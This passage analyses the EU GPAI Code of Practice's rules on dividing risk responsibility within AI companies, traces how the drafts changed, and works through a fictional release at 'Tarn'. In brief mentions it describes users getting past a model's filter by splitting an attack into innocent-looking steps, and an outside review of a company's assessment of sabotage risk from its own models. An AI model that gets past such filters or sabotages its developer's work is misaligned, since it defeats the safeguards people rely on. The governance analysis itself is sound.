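All three drafts included other provisions that supported the division of responsibility, one of which required signatories to assess their own Framework. In November the drafters proposed an annual assessment of whether the Framework was adequate and whether the company was following it, with the results going to the board. In December they split this into an adequacy assessment at least every six months and an adherence assessment six months after a model's release, and allowed internal auditors to do the work. Many stakeholders, especially providers, objected that this meant too much paperwork for too little benefit. The March draft removed the separate adherence assessment and required a general assessment of the Framework every 12 months, or sooner after a material change, while keeping a separate adequacy assessment for new models.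 Signatories still had to give the results to the supervisory function or another independent body, within five business days.

This weakened assurance. Schuett thought auditors were well placed to judge whether a company follows its Framework, and this is the question on which management is most likely to be too generous to itself. The March draft still required updated Model Reports to include a check on adherence, and the general assessment covered whether there was strong reason to believe that the company would follow the Framework over the next 12 months.

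External assessment caused a sharper dispute. The November draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment. Providers replied that there were too few qualified assessors and that the rule could become a system of prior approval. Other stakeholders insisted on mandatory testing. In December the drafters limited the duty to providers that could not show that their model added no risk beyond models already on the market, or that lacked the expertise to assess a risk themselves. The March draft required external assessment from November 2025, except for models that were similarly safe to existing ones or safely derived from them. A provider that searched properly and found no qualified assessor could continue, but had to allow for the extra uncertainty.

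Successive drafts narrowed the protection for staff who report concerns but extended it to more companies. The first two drafts relied on the EU's whistleblowing directive, and the second repeated the directive's main obligations for companies with more than 50 employees. Some stakeholders worried that paraphrasing the directive would create legal ambiguity, while several small companies and civil society groups wanted to keep the reference. The drafters moved the reference to a proposed recital and replaced it with Commitment II.13 of the March draft, which banned companies of any size from retaliating against any worker who gives the authorities information about systemic risk.

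Few of the published comments concerned the allocation of responsibility, though stakeholders had several opportunities to raise it. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the survey on the first draft 354 and the survey on the second 336. Participants in the first survey answered separately for each measure on its form, the European Commission's *Provide your feedback to the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). In their notes on the third draft, the drafters reported that "some" stakeholders had found the December text on responsibility too prescriptive, while "many" had concerns about adequacy assessments and external assessors. This is a crude indicator, but it suggests that the four roles were not a major point of dispute.

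The drafters did not say which groups had complained about responsibility. They attributed part of the criticism to some readers mistaking the performance indicators for obligations. Respondents also often asked for a list of existing standards that would count as compliance, which led to the four texts in the March draft. Commentators outside the surveys also tended to focus on other matters. Küsters (2025) welcomed the second draft's progress in *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, an analysis for the think tank cep, and listed ambiguous language, unclear deployment decisions and obstacles to wider participation as the remaining problems.

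Requests in the consultations for stronger oversight led the drafters to add internal audit to the December draft as one of its examples. In response to complaints that the text was too prescriptive, they stated in March that the detailed arrangements were not the only way to comply. Neither side seems to have objected to the basic idea of separating the people who run risky activities from those who check them.

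### What companies had already described

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report published at Oxford, compared the third draft of the Code with safety frameworks, model cards and similar public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures in the safety and security section, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

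That count covers the section as a whole, so it does not show that five companies had described all four roles. A company that mentions a safety committee, for example, has said something about internal responsibility even if it has no auditors. The researchers also did not try to judge full compliance, and a relevant passage can fall far short of it.

Schuett's revised paper gives a better idea of the individual roles, at least for October 2024. Boards had some oversight. OpenAI's framework allowed its board to overrule senior management on certain decisions, and Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Support and monitoring were only partly in place. OpenAI had announced a Safety Advisory Group with members from several parts of the company, and Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council that dealt mostly with its ethics principles.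 Schuett could not tell whether any of the developers had a central risk function, and he did not separately examine which executives owned the risk.

Assurance was the weakest of the roles Schuett covered. Outside organisations such as METR, a research group that tests what models can do, had evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also had a team whose job was to show how its own safety methods could fail. This work tested models and techniques. A board needs assurance of internal governance to know whether its risk processes work, but Schuett found hardly any at the companies, so the drafters were asking them to build something new for this role.

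### From the third draft to the final text

The drafters kept the four responsibilities and the five levels in the final Code. They mainly changed the presumption and the neighbouring commitments.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to benefit from the presumption | Follow one of four existing texts, or adopt the full set of arrangements | Adopt the full set of arrangements |
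| Oversight, in that set | A committee of the supervisory function | Such a committee, or other suitable independent bodies |
| Ownership | Managing systemic risks | The same, including the response to serious incidents |
| Assurance, in that set | Internal audit, independent of the executives and following industry best practices | Internal audit "or equivalent", with "appropriate" assurance activities |
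| Simpler arrangements | For SMEs | For SMEs and SMCs |
| Adequacy of the Framework | A separate Commitment | Part of Commitment 1, on the Framework |
| External assessors | A separate Commitment | Part of the rules on model evaluation |
| Non-retaliation | A separate Commitment | Part of Measure 8.3, on risk culture |

After the list of existing texts was removed, a large developer could no longer gain the presumption by following a NIST framework that does not mention internal audit. But the drafters also relaxed the remaining way to gain it, because the words "or equivalent" allow a company to rely on something other than a conventional internal audit department.

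## The text of July 2025: what each layer must do

Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also lists five levels, which are groups of people ranging from the board to outside auditors, and a signatory allocates the responsibilities across them.

### Four jobs across five levels

The lists do not match one to one. Top executives hold two of the four jobs, ownership extends down to the operational teams, and assurance can involve people inside and outside the company.

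| Responsibility | Duty | Suggested holder | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or independent bodies | Supervisory function or independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks, the processes for dealing with them and the response to serious incidents | Executives such as the Head of Research or Head of Product | Executive function, then operational teams |
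| Support and monitoring | Support and monitor those processes | An executive such as a Chief Risk Officer | Executive function |
| Assurance | Tell the supervisory function, or another independent body, whether those processes are adequate | A Chief Audit Executive, Head of Internal Audit or similar | Internal and external assurance providers |

Every signatory must define and allocate the responsibilities. The suggested holders come from the arrangements that trigger the presumption in Measure 8.1, so a company may choose others. But it cannot leave out any of the four jobs, because the Measure introduces them with the word "includes". Samwald and colleagues define "including", in all its grammatical forms, as introducing a minimum list that may have more items.

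Only the owner manages the risks themselves, while the other three roles deal with the company's "processes and measures". For example, testing every new model for its ability to help build a biological weapon is a process, and a filter that blocks requests for such help is a measure. A board committee can therefore do its job without deciding whether a particular model is dangerous, as long as it knows how the company decides.

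### Oversight

The Code of Practice suggests giving oversight to "a specific committee" of the supervisory function, or to one or more suitable independent bodies. The word "specific" is important because if systemic risk is discussed only by the full board, no one in particular has the job of overseeing it.

The Code does not provide the committee with staff or set a minimum number of meetings. It also does not require the committee to produce anything, such as a written opinion, or to vote on releases. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers one way to fill in the details. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer and drew mainly on the Code, but warns that the draft may not fully comply with the Code and does not represent METR's own recommendations.

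In METR's example, the committee meets at least quarterly and its members have enough risk expertise. They take serious concerns to the rest of the board without going through the chief executive. This direct reporting would help most in a company whose chief executive also chairs the board and controls its agenda.

The Code sets no minimum number of committee meetings, but a committee that met once a year to read a summary would be hard to defend. In recital (i), signatories accept that the Commitments should be interpreted in light of their objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A yearly meeting would do little to assess or mitigate those risks in a company that releases a new model every few months.

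### Ownership

The owner is an executive, such as the Head of Research, who also runs the business activity that may create the risk. That executive can act on bad news by changing how the company trains a model, restricting who uses it or delaying its release.

Below them, operational managers take responsibility for parts of the business, such as a research domain or a product. The number of levels depends on the company's complexity. For example, the Head of Research might own the risks from all models, while the manager of the coding assistant owns the risk that customers use it for cyber attacks.

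Dividing responsibility by product works less well for a risk that appears in every product. Harmful manipulation could occur through a chatbot, a search tool and a voice assistant, and each product manager would see only part of it. METR therefore lets the owner also assign operational managers to track specific systemic risks. That seems sensible, provided each manager knows which risks and products they cover.

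The owner also manages the response to serious incidents, which links the role directly to Commitment 9. The signatory must send the AI Office, and national authorities where applicable, an initial report within a time limit that depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training);
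- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The deadline for the initial report runs from when the signatory learns of its model's involvement. The signatory must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm, directly or indirectly. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the signatory's response so far. The signatory then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

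An owner who first hears of an incident on a Friday evening may therefore have to report it on Sunday. In practice, somebody with the authority to send the report has to be on call. Measure 9.1 also requires the company to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media, but does not assign this search to anyone.

The final report must analyze the root cause, including any failure of the company's safeguards. The owner probably chose those safeguards and may have approved the release. It makes sense for the owner to lead the emergency response, because speed is important and the owner controls the model. But the owner is less well placed to judge impartially what went wrong, and the Code does not require anyone else to check the analysis.

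### Support and monitoring

The executive in charge of support and monitoring helps the owners manage risk and checks how they do it. The Code gives two example titles, Chief Risk Officer and "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework". This executive must not also be responsible for core business that may produce systemic risk, such as research or product development. That rules out the head of research and presumably the chief executive, who is responsible for all of the company's business.

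The ban covers what the executive is responsible for but not whom they report to, so a chief risk officer may still report to a chief executive who wants an early release. METR keeps the ban and adds that the executive it covers should ensure that risk management runs properly but should not be the risk owner.

The role includes conducting risk assessments, so it mainly produces the company's evidence about each model. Under Commitments 2 and 3, someone has to write scenarios of how harm could occur, test what the model can do, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be as simple as a rating of "moderate" or as detailed as a probability distribution.

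The chief risk officer will need specialists for this work, though Measure 8.1 does not name any staff below the executive. The teams that evaluate models are the obvious candidates. Appendix 3.4 of the chapter requires them to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, which a doctorate or three years' relevant work experience indicates. They must also have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

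The Code does not specify which department these teams belong to. Many companies might leave them in research, close to the engineers who understand the model. The evaluators' pay and promotion would then depend on an executive whose model release they could delay. If the chief risk officer is responsible for conducting the assessments but the people who carry them out work for the head of research, separating the two executives will not achieve much.

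In Measure 8.1, "monitoring" means watching the company's processes, whereas "post-market monitoring" in Measure 3.5 means watching a released model, for instance by collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws or searching public forums for signs of misuse. The Code does not assign post-market monitoring to a particular role. A product manager will usually see the complaints first, but the chief risk officer needs them to keep the assessment up to date.

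### Assurance

The person in charge of assurance tells the supervisory function, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's risk processes are adequate. The Code suggests a chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a relevant sub-committee. An internal audit function "or equivalent" supports whoever holds the role, with external assurance "as appropriate". The company's internal assurance activities must also be "appropriate", which is almost circular because the glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk.

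The Code applies the words "if available" to the levels for internal and external assurance providers, but not to the responsibility for assurance, so a company without auditors still has to decide who will provide assurance.

The auditor gives the board a judgement, but the Code does not prescribe its form, how often it is due or what the auditor should examine. METR's example supplies some of these details, partly using methods that Schuett had proposed. In it, the head of internal audit is independent of the executives and reports directly to the board. Audits can cover whether the company complies with its Framework, whether the Framework is good enough, and whether the risk processes work. Independent third parties also report at least quarterly, and employees can comment anonymously on their reports.

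The METR arrangement is stricter than the Code, especially in its frequency. It also addresses a problem with yearly audits, which is that an AI company may have released several models by the time an auditor reports on the tests of one.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), a paper on putting Commitment 8 into practice, proposes that auditors give assurance on controls at three levels: the model, the system around it and the company's governance. An auditor might check how the company tests a model for dangerous knowledge, whether a chatbot's filters work as documented, and whether the chief risk officer can delay a release in practice. Companies would adapt the approach to their own maturity, appetite for risk and security needs.

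### Auditing a process and testing a model

External assurance in Measure 8.1 means that an outside provider, such as an auditing firm, examines how the company manages risk. It differs from the external evaluation in Appendix 3.5, in which outside evaluators test a model.

Suppose an outside laboratory finds that a model gives useful help with making a nerve agent. This is an evaluation of the model. An outside auditor would check whether the laboratory had access to the right version, whether anyone softened its findings before they reached the head of research, and whether the company changed its decision because of them. A company could hire excellent evaluators and ignore them, or it could have a well-run decision process that relied on weak tests.

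The Code has much firmer rules for evaluation. Before a release, adequately qualified independent external evaluators must test the model. The two exceptions are much the same as in the March draft. One covers models that are similarly safe or safer. The other covers signatories that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified.

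The glossary defines "independent external" as free of financial, operational and management dependence on the signatory. The Model Report includes the evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, so the AI Office sees them. After release, the signatory must also give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The signatory normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

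The Code gives none of this detail for external assurance. Measure 8.1 mentions "third-party auditors" as an example but does not call them "independent external", so the glossary's test of independence does not directly apply. Their findings go to the board or another independent body, and the Code does not require the company to send them to the AI Office.

The regulator's later work has also concentrated on evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring their qualifications and independence at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. The Office wants evaluators to have expertise in the risk concerned and to be free of the provider's influence. The proposal does not cover people who audit a company's risk processes. The Office's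 report on the workshop gives its current views, which may change as the field develops.

Under Appendix 4.5, a company whose internal expertise is inadequate must have independent outsiders review its security regularly. These reviewers test safeguards against theft and intrusion, and the company includes any available reports in its Model Report, subject to confidentiality. The reviewers can tell the board whether the company protects its models well, but not whether its decisions about releasing them are sound.

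The boundary between audit and evaluation is still partly unsettled. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* leaves future research to clarify how internal auditors, external evaluators, internal safety teams and boards should divide the work.

### Decisions without a named holder

Measure 8.1 assigns two tasks from other Commitments to particular roles in larger companies. Owners manage the response to serious incidents, and the executive for support and monitoring conducts risk assessments. The Code assigns most other tasks only to "Signatories", so each company has to decide who carries them out.

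One such task is confirming the Framework, which the company must do within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model under Article 52(1) of the Act, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The glossary defines "confirmed" as having received the "required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". If those procedures require only the chief executive's signature, the company can confirm the Framework without the approval of the board committee that oversees it.

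A signatory must assess its Framework every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if it has reason to believe that the Framework, or its adherence to it, is no longer good enough. A serious incident or near miss may be such a reason. The March draft had dropped the separate assessment of adherence, but the final text makes adherence half of the yearly assessment. The signatory must list each time it departed from the Framework and explain why, and must plan remedies if it might do so again.

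The chief risk officer knows the Framework well but may have written much of it. The auditors are a better choice to assess adherence, because they can compare the written rules with what happened. The Code does not require either to be involved. It also drops the March draft's rule that the results must go to the supervisory function or another independent body. The simplified arrangements for small companies give approval of the assessment as an example of what the board might do, so the board of a small company now has a clearer task here than the board of a large one.

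The most important gap concerns the decision that a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the signatory compares the model with criteria in its Framework, usually capability tiers, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if the systemic risks are acceptable.

The glossary defines "systemic risk assessment" as identifying the risk, analysing it and determining whether it is acceptable. If "conducting risk assessments" in Measure 8.1 has this meaning, the chief risk officer determines whether the risk is acceptable. But the owner manages the "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes", which would include the same determination.

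The best reading is probably that the chief risk officer's team applies the criteria and reports whether the model meets them, and the owner then decides whether to go ahead. This gives both executives a substantive role, and it gives the chief risk officer something close to a veto, because the owner may not proceed after an unfavourable finding. However, the text does not stop a company from letting the owner make both decisions after hearing the chief risk officer's advice.

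The Model Report, which the AI Office receives by the time of the release, also has no named author. The chief risk officer's team can supply the test results, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the owner can describe the safeguards. Somebody then has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. An owner who wants the release may be tempted to keep that list short.

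The company does have to disclose how it filled these gaps. It must set out the division of responsibility in its Framework and describe in the Model Report how it decided to proceed. Measure 10.1 also requires it to keep track of its key decisions on systemic risk and to give the AI Office this information on request. The AI Office can therefore ask who approved a release and compare the answer with the Framework.

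### Resources and risk culture

Under Measure 8.2, management bodies must oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. These resources (people, money, information and computing power) must be appropriate for the systemic risks. Without this requirement, a company could satisfy the wording on support and monitoring with a chief risk officer who had two assistants and no computing budget, and who could therefore do little of the work.

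Computing power is an unusual item in a rule on corporate governance, but evaluators need it to run a model many times, repeat failed tests and make tests long enough to measure what the model can do. Researchers want the same chips to train the next model. If the head of research decides how to share them, the evaluators may get only what the researchers don't use.

"Management bodies" covers both executives and the people who supervise them, so the Measure does not specify which of them should oversee the allocation. There is a good case for involving the supervisory function, because the executives are competing for the resources. METR gives the task to "our management", which a company could read as excluding the board.

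Overseers and auditors do not work with the models every day, so access to information is probably their most important resource. METR lists questions that people with risk responsibilities should be able to get answered, such as whether the company has internal models far more capable than the public knows, whether a small group of employees could end up in control of very powerful systems with little oversight, and what share of computing power goes to projects that are secret even within the company. A board that receives only the test results for the next product would not learn any of this.

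Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and to ensure that people with risk responsibilities take "a reasoned and balanced approach". Most of the text gives examples of a healthy culture. In these examples, leaders explain the Framework to staff, and employees can challenge decisions about systemic risk. The people who assess the risks have enough independence and the right incentives to do so without bias. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company acts on the reports it receives.

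This supports the division of labour in Measure 8.1. If evaluators lose their bonus when a release slips, they have a reason to find that a model is safe, whoever they report to. A survey can make a company look good when its staff have stopped noticing problems, so an auditor would want to see examples of challenges that changed a decision.

The list also gives non-retaliation against people who reasonably believe what they tell the authorities as just an example, which is weaker than the separate commitment in the March draft. Any duties under the EU's whistleblowing directive still apply. The drafters thought the legal protection was too limited. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, they recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel where AI whistleblowers could report anonymously.

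### One release through the four roles

Tarn is a fictional company in Dublin with 1,500 employees and a single board. In January it starts training its first model above the Act's threshold, and it plans to release the model on 1 June as a coding assistant. It notifies the Commission on 1 February, so it has until 1 March to confirm its Framework.

Tarn's own rules require the board's risk committee, made up of three non-executive directors, to approve the document. The committee sends back the first version because it is unclear who can stop a release. The new version names the head of research as owner and the chief risk officer as the executive for support and monitoring. It also bars any release until the chief risk officer has found in writing that the risks are acceptable. The committee approves this version on 24 February, and Tarn sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five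 business days.

The head of research delegates responsibility for the risk of cyber attacks to the manager of the coding group. In April the chief risk officer's team begins its tests. Under the Framework, a model reaches the critical tier for cyber risk if it can break into a company network without human help. The model fails every time, but one evaluator notices that most attempts ran out of computing budget about halfway through. With a larger budget, the model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 20.

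The coding manager objects that the test network had no active defenders, and the head of research agrees. The chief risk officer replies that many real companies have none either. An outside laboratory reports that users can get past the model's filter by splitting an attack into innocent-looking steps. The chief risk officer finds the risk unacceptable.

Tarn therefore cannot release the model on 1 June. It has to reduce the risk and then identify, analyse and judge it again. The head of research decides how to reduce it. The coding group builds a monitor that examines a user's whole session instead of single requests, and Tarn restricts the model to vetted customers. After another round of tests, including new ones by the outside laboratory, the chief risk officer finds the remaining risk acceptable, and the head of research approves the release.

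The model goes on sale on 5 July. The AI Office receives the Model Report the same day, with the laboratory's reports attached. The Model Report lists conditions that would undermine Tarn's reasoning, including evidence that vetted customers are misusing the model.

The head of internal audit has not tested the model or taken part in the decision. In August the auditors examine how Tarn reached it. They find that the evaluators asked for 20 business days for the first round of tests but got nine, because training overran and nobody moved the release date. The evaluators' computing power also came out of the research department's budget. The head of internal audit tells the risk committee that the written process is adequate but that the timetable and the budget undermine it. At the committee's request, the board reserves computing power for evaluation and bars the research department from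 using it.

In October a logistics company traces a break-in to a Tarn account. A contractor working for a vetted customer has used the model to steal shipping data. Tarn must send its initial report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The head of research closes the account, warns other customers and sends the report on the fourth day. The chief risk officer's team reassesses the risk and Tarn updates its Model Report. Tarn also decides to assess its Framework now rather than wait for the following July.

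In a draft of the root cause analysis, the head of research blames the customer for failing to check the contractor. The risk committee asks the auditors to review the draft, although the Code does not require this. The auditors read the monitor's logs and find that it had flagged the contractor's sessions three times, but that nobody in the coding group was assigned to read alerts at weekends. Tarn includes both causes in its final report to the AI Office.

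## The text of July 2025: what it takes from the three-lines model and what it changes

Tarn is organised much like a bank. The head of research takes and manages risks, like the lender who recommended the furniture loan. The chief risk officer's team resembles a bank's risk function, the internal auditors examine the work of both, and the risk committee acts for the board. The Code's four roles follow the three-lines model closely but differ from it in several ways, some of which weaken the model's checks.

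### How closely the roles match

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, does not name the three-lines model in Commitment 8. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of the Commitment published on 28 October 2026, does not name it in its abstract either, and refers there only to "best practices from other safety-critical industries".

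The earlier drafts are better evidence. The December 2024 draft cited the IIA's model in two of its examples, and the March 2025 draft listed it among four texts that a signatory could follow. So the drafters knew the model and at one stage accepted it as a sufficient way to organise a company. In their opening statement to the March draft, which the European Commission published, the chairs credited the literature on AI governance and industry best practice only in general terms. The match between each role in the final text and a particular line is an inference from the wording.

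| Role in the Code | Counterpart in the three-lines model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Governing body | An independent council can replace the board, and the role does not include setting the appetite for risk |
| Ownership | First line | Several executives may share the role |
| Support and monitoring | Second line | The executive conducts the risk assessments and may not run core business |
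| Assurance | Third line | The text has no express rule on independence, and it brings in external assurance |

Ownership is the closest match, because both texts assign each risk to the people whose work creates it. They differ slightly in that the Code refers to "suitable members" of the executive function, in the plural, whereas Schuett advised against splitting the top role.

### Who challenges the risk assessments?

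In a bank, the loan officer judges whether a borrower can repay, and the risk analyst challenges that judgement. Schuett divided the work in the same way between an AI company's researchers and its risk specialists. In the arrangements that trigger the Code's presumption, however, the chief risk officer conducts the assessments. The word "challenge" appears in Measure 8.3, which gives the freedom to challenge decisions as one example of a healthy risk culture, but not in the description of the chief risk officer's role.

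A good argument for the change is that a team that runs its own tests has the raw results, instead of relying on what the business tells it, as Kerviel's colleagues did. The team also has less to gain from a release than the head of research does. The IIA's principles do not forbid the arrangement, since the 2020 text allows companies to blend the work of the business and the risk function.

But then nobody does the job of the bank's analyst. The owner will contest a finding that blocks a release but has little reason to contest a reassuring one, so mistakes that make a model look safe may go unchallenged. In the Tarn example, one evaluator happened to notice that most of the simulated attacks had run out of computing budget. If the whole team had missed this, the head of research would have received a reassuring result and might have released the model on 1 June.

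External evaluators are the most promising substitute, because they normally test the model before its release. But they are not involved when a company uses one of the two exceptions in Appendix 3.5. Internal auditors usually arrive later and look at the process. The AI Office receives random samples from each relevant evaluation, which should help it interpret the results itself. It may not get them until the day of the release, though.

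A company could also create the missing challenge inside the chief risk officer's department by having one team run the tests and another try to show that those tests understate the risk. This would cost little compared with training a model, and it would fit the IIA's idea that challenge is the risk specialists' job.

### Independence for the risk officer but not expressly for the auditor

The Code's ban on combining support and monitoring with core business is stricter than the IIA's 2020 revision of the three-lines model. In *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*, Zack welcomed the revision's recognition that the lines can blur and that variations on the model can work.

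The drafters had reason to be stricter than the three-lines model, because a head of research who also ran the risk function would be judging a release they had spent a year working towards. Barring people from holding both roles narrows the choice of candidates, since the people who best understand a frontier model often run the research. The bar is less severe than it looks, because it covers only current responsibilities and sets no waiting period. A head of research could hand over the department on Friday, start as chief risk officer on Monday, and assess a model they had just built.

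The Code has no equivalent prohibition for the assurance role. Read literally, it would allow the chief risk officer to hold that role too, and so to tell the board whether the officer's own assessments were adequate. That would breach the IIA's Principle 5, under which auditors do not give assurance on work they run or have recently run. The March draft required internal audit to be independent of the executives, but the final text omits that wording.

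A defender of the Code could argue that it did not need explicit rules on auditors' independence. The IIA lets companies combine the first two lines, so the drafters needed a rule to keep those apart. But professional standards already stop auditors from auditing their own work, and a title such as "Chief Audit Executive" implies those standards. The Code also lists internal assurance providers as a separate level from executives and operational teams. Signatories also accept that the Measures should serve the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, and self-review serves that purpose poorly.

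This defence is convincing for a company that sets up a conventional audit department, but much weaker for one that relies on the words "or equivalent", because the Code does not require the equivalent to meet the audit profession's standards. Samwald and colleagues also allow "a relevant sub-committee" to hold the assurance role. If it were a sub-committee of the board's risk committee, the overseers would in effect be providing assurance on their own work.

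The lack of an independence requirement is the most serious departure from the three-lines model. Without independence, assurance is just more monitoring, and the board has no reliable way to find out that the chief risk officer is wrong. The AI Office could easily fix this. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with its guidance, so it could state that nobody may give assurance on work they are responsible for.

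### A council in place of the board

The Code allows "another suitable independent body (such as a council or board)" to oversee systemic risk in place of the supervisory function. Schuett had proposed a similar body, but only to share the auditors' work.

This could be an improvement in a company where the founder chose most of the board. Directors are usually part-time, many lack the expertise to read a model evaluation, and some represent investors who would lose money from a delay. A council of specialists without shares might ask better questions. The option also suits a developer within a larger group, such as Google DeepMind, because a subsidiary's directors may have little say over its strategy.

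The IIA's model relies on a governing body with authority over management. Schuett pointed out that a board can replace the chief executive, block a partnership or change how the company governs risk. A council may have none of these powers, and the Code does not define what makes it independent or "suitable". Under Measure 8.2, overseeing resources is left to the "management bodies", so a council could discover that the evaluators have too little computing power but be unable to get them more.

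The auditors, too, may report to the council instead of the supervisory function, so the directors, who could act on a bad finding, might never hear about it. A company would do better to have a council alongside a board committee than to replace the committee. The Code permits having both, since it allows more than one body to share the oversight, but does not require it.

The Code also leaves out one of the board's main jobs in the three-lines model, deciding how much risk the organisation is willing to take. It does not require the board to approve the criteria for acceptable risk.

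Directors' willingness to take risks is a poor standard for systemic risk, which is a principled reason to avoid the language of risk appetite. A bank's board decides how much the bank can afford to lose, but the public would bear most of the harm from a large-scale attack that used an AI model. The Code instead makes the company justify its criteria in a document that it must give to the AI Office. Someone in the company still has to write those criteria, and if the directors have no part in this, the choice falls to executives who want to release models.

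### Outside auditors within the scheme

The IIA places external assurance providers outside the organisation, but the Code lists them among the "levels of their organisation", even though their value depends on being independent of it. Their inclusion moves the Code only part of the way towards the fourth line that Arndorfer and Minto proposed for banks, because Measure 8.1 gives the AI Office no role.

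Outsiders can supply skills that a new audit department lacks, and they make its findings more credible. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* warns that people outside the company may see purely internal work as "marking one's own homework". It favours a mixed arrangement in which an internal chief audit executive plans the audits and brings in specialists for some of them. METR's assessment of Anthropic's internal report on the risk of sabotage by its models is an example of outside review.

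The same example shows the limits of outside review, because METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them. Companies have good security reasons to restrict access, but the restrictions leave an outside reviewer in much the same position as a bank's risk function that sees only what the business shows it. Auditing firms may also have conflicts of interest if they sell advice or software to the company.

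For these reasons, Schuett saw external audit as a complement to internal audit, not a replacement. The Code's definition of assurance is consistent with this view, since it requires "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance". On this point, the Code differs from the three-lines model mostly in presentation.

A more practical danger is that companies will count the wrong things as external assurance. The gap Schuett noticed in 2024 remained in December 2025, when *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found that most assurance consisted of security certificates and tests of particular models. Little of it covered governance as a whole or whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. A board could receive several impressive reports of this kind without learning whether anyone can stop a release.

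### Do the criticisms from banking carry over?

The complaint about skills applies differently to AI developers. Their evaluators, unlike the control staff at Société Générale, may know as much as the people they check, but such experts are scarce and more than one line needs them. If an engineer designs a filter against cyber attacks and then moves to internal audit, Principle 5 forbids them to examine the filter, even though they are the best-qualified person to do it.

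The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which the auditor stays away from their former work. But AI technology changes quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* puts the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so a one-year cooling-off period would cover roughly three releases, and much of what the auditor knew from that work would be out of date by the end.

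The shortage of AI specialists is a weaker excuse for having no auditors than it seems. The same paper distinguishes audits of the model, which need these specialists, from audits of the surrounding systems and of governance. Ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the work on systems, and governance audits rely mainly on interviews and documents. Tarn's auditors needed no machine learning expertise to check the dates and discover that the evaluators had received nine days instead of twenty. It would make sense to put most of the specialists in the chief risk officer's team, where they can affect a release, and lend a few to the auditors for models those specialists did not assess.

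Audits that look only at governance recreate the false sense of security that was the Parliamentary Commission's main complaint. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. An AI company could have equally tidy documents and a filter that does not work. Its directors may be less able to notice than a bank's, because a failed model evaluation is harder to understand than a loan loss. At least some audits therefore have to include technical checks, even if experts are scarce.

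Late audits are a bigger problem for AI companies than for banks. An auditor who reviews the furniture loan after a year may still be in time, since the borrower has years left to repay. The threat from an AI model can change within months. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyber attacks in which people were still closely directing its model, and by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. Auditors can respond with unscheduled reviews, which give limited assurance within six to eight weeks, but even these may finish after the model under review has been released.

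*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company zero for internal audit, external audit and a board risk committee because its published framework mentioned none of them. The score measures only disclosure, so the company may have had some of them in practice.

The complaint about duplicated work is weaker when applied to AI developers. Schuett argued that companies facing catastrophic risks should err on the side of too much coverage, because a gap could do far more harm than a repeated test. This holds for the most serious risks in the Code, such as help with biological weapons, but it doesn't justify having three departments fill in the same form.

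Under the Code, executives could still largely rely on the "Murder on the Orient Express" excuse, that everyone was involved and so no one person is to blame. Britain responded to this excuse in banking by making named senior managers individually responsible. Measure 8.1 makes a company assign each role, which should at least show whose job it was to act. But only the company makes the commitment, and the Code sets no penalty for an executive who fails to act. Whether a head of research faces consequences for ignoring a warning depends on the people above them, and in many companies that means a chief executive who also wanted to release the model.

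## The text of July 2025: how much choice providers keep

Tarn's chief risk officer is barred from running research or product development only because Tarn follows the arrangements listed in Measure 8.1. Another signatory could give the job to an executive who runs research and still fulfil the Measure, but it would need good reasons, and the AI Office could ask to see them.

### A firm duty and an optional list

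Measure 8.1 has three steps. The first requires providers to define all four roles, with no exceptions for small or unusually organised companies.

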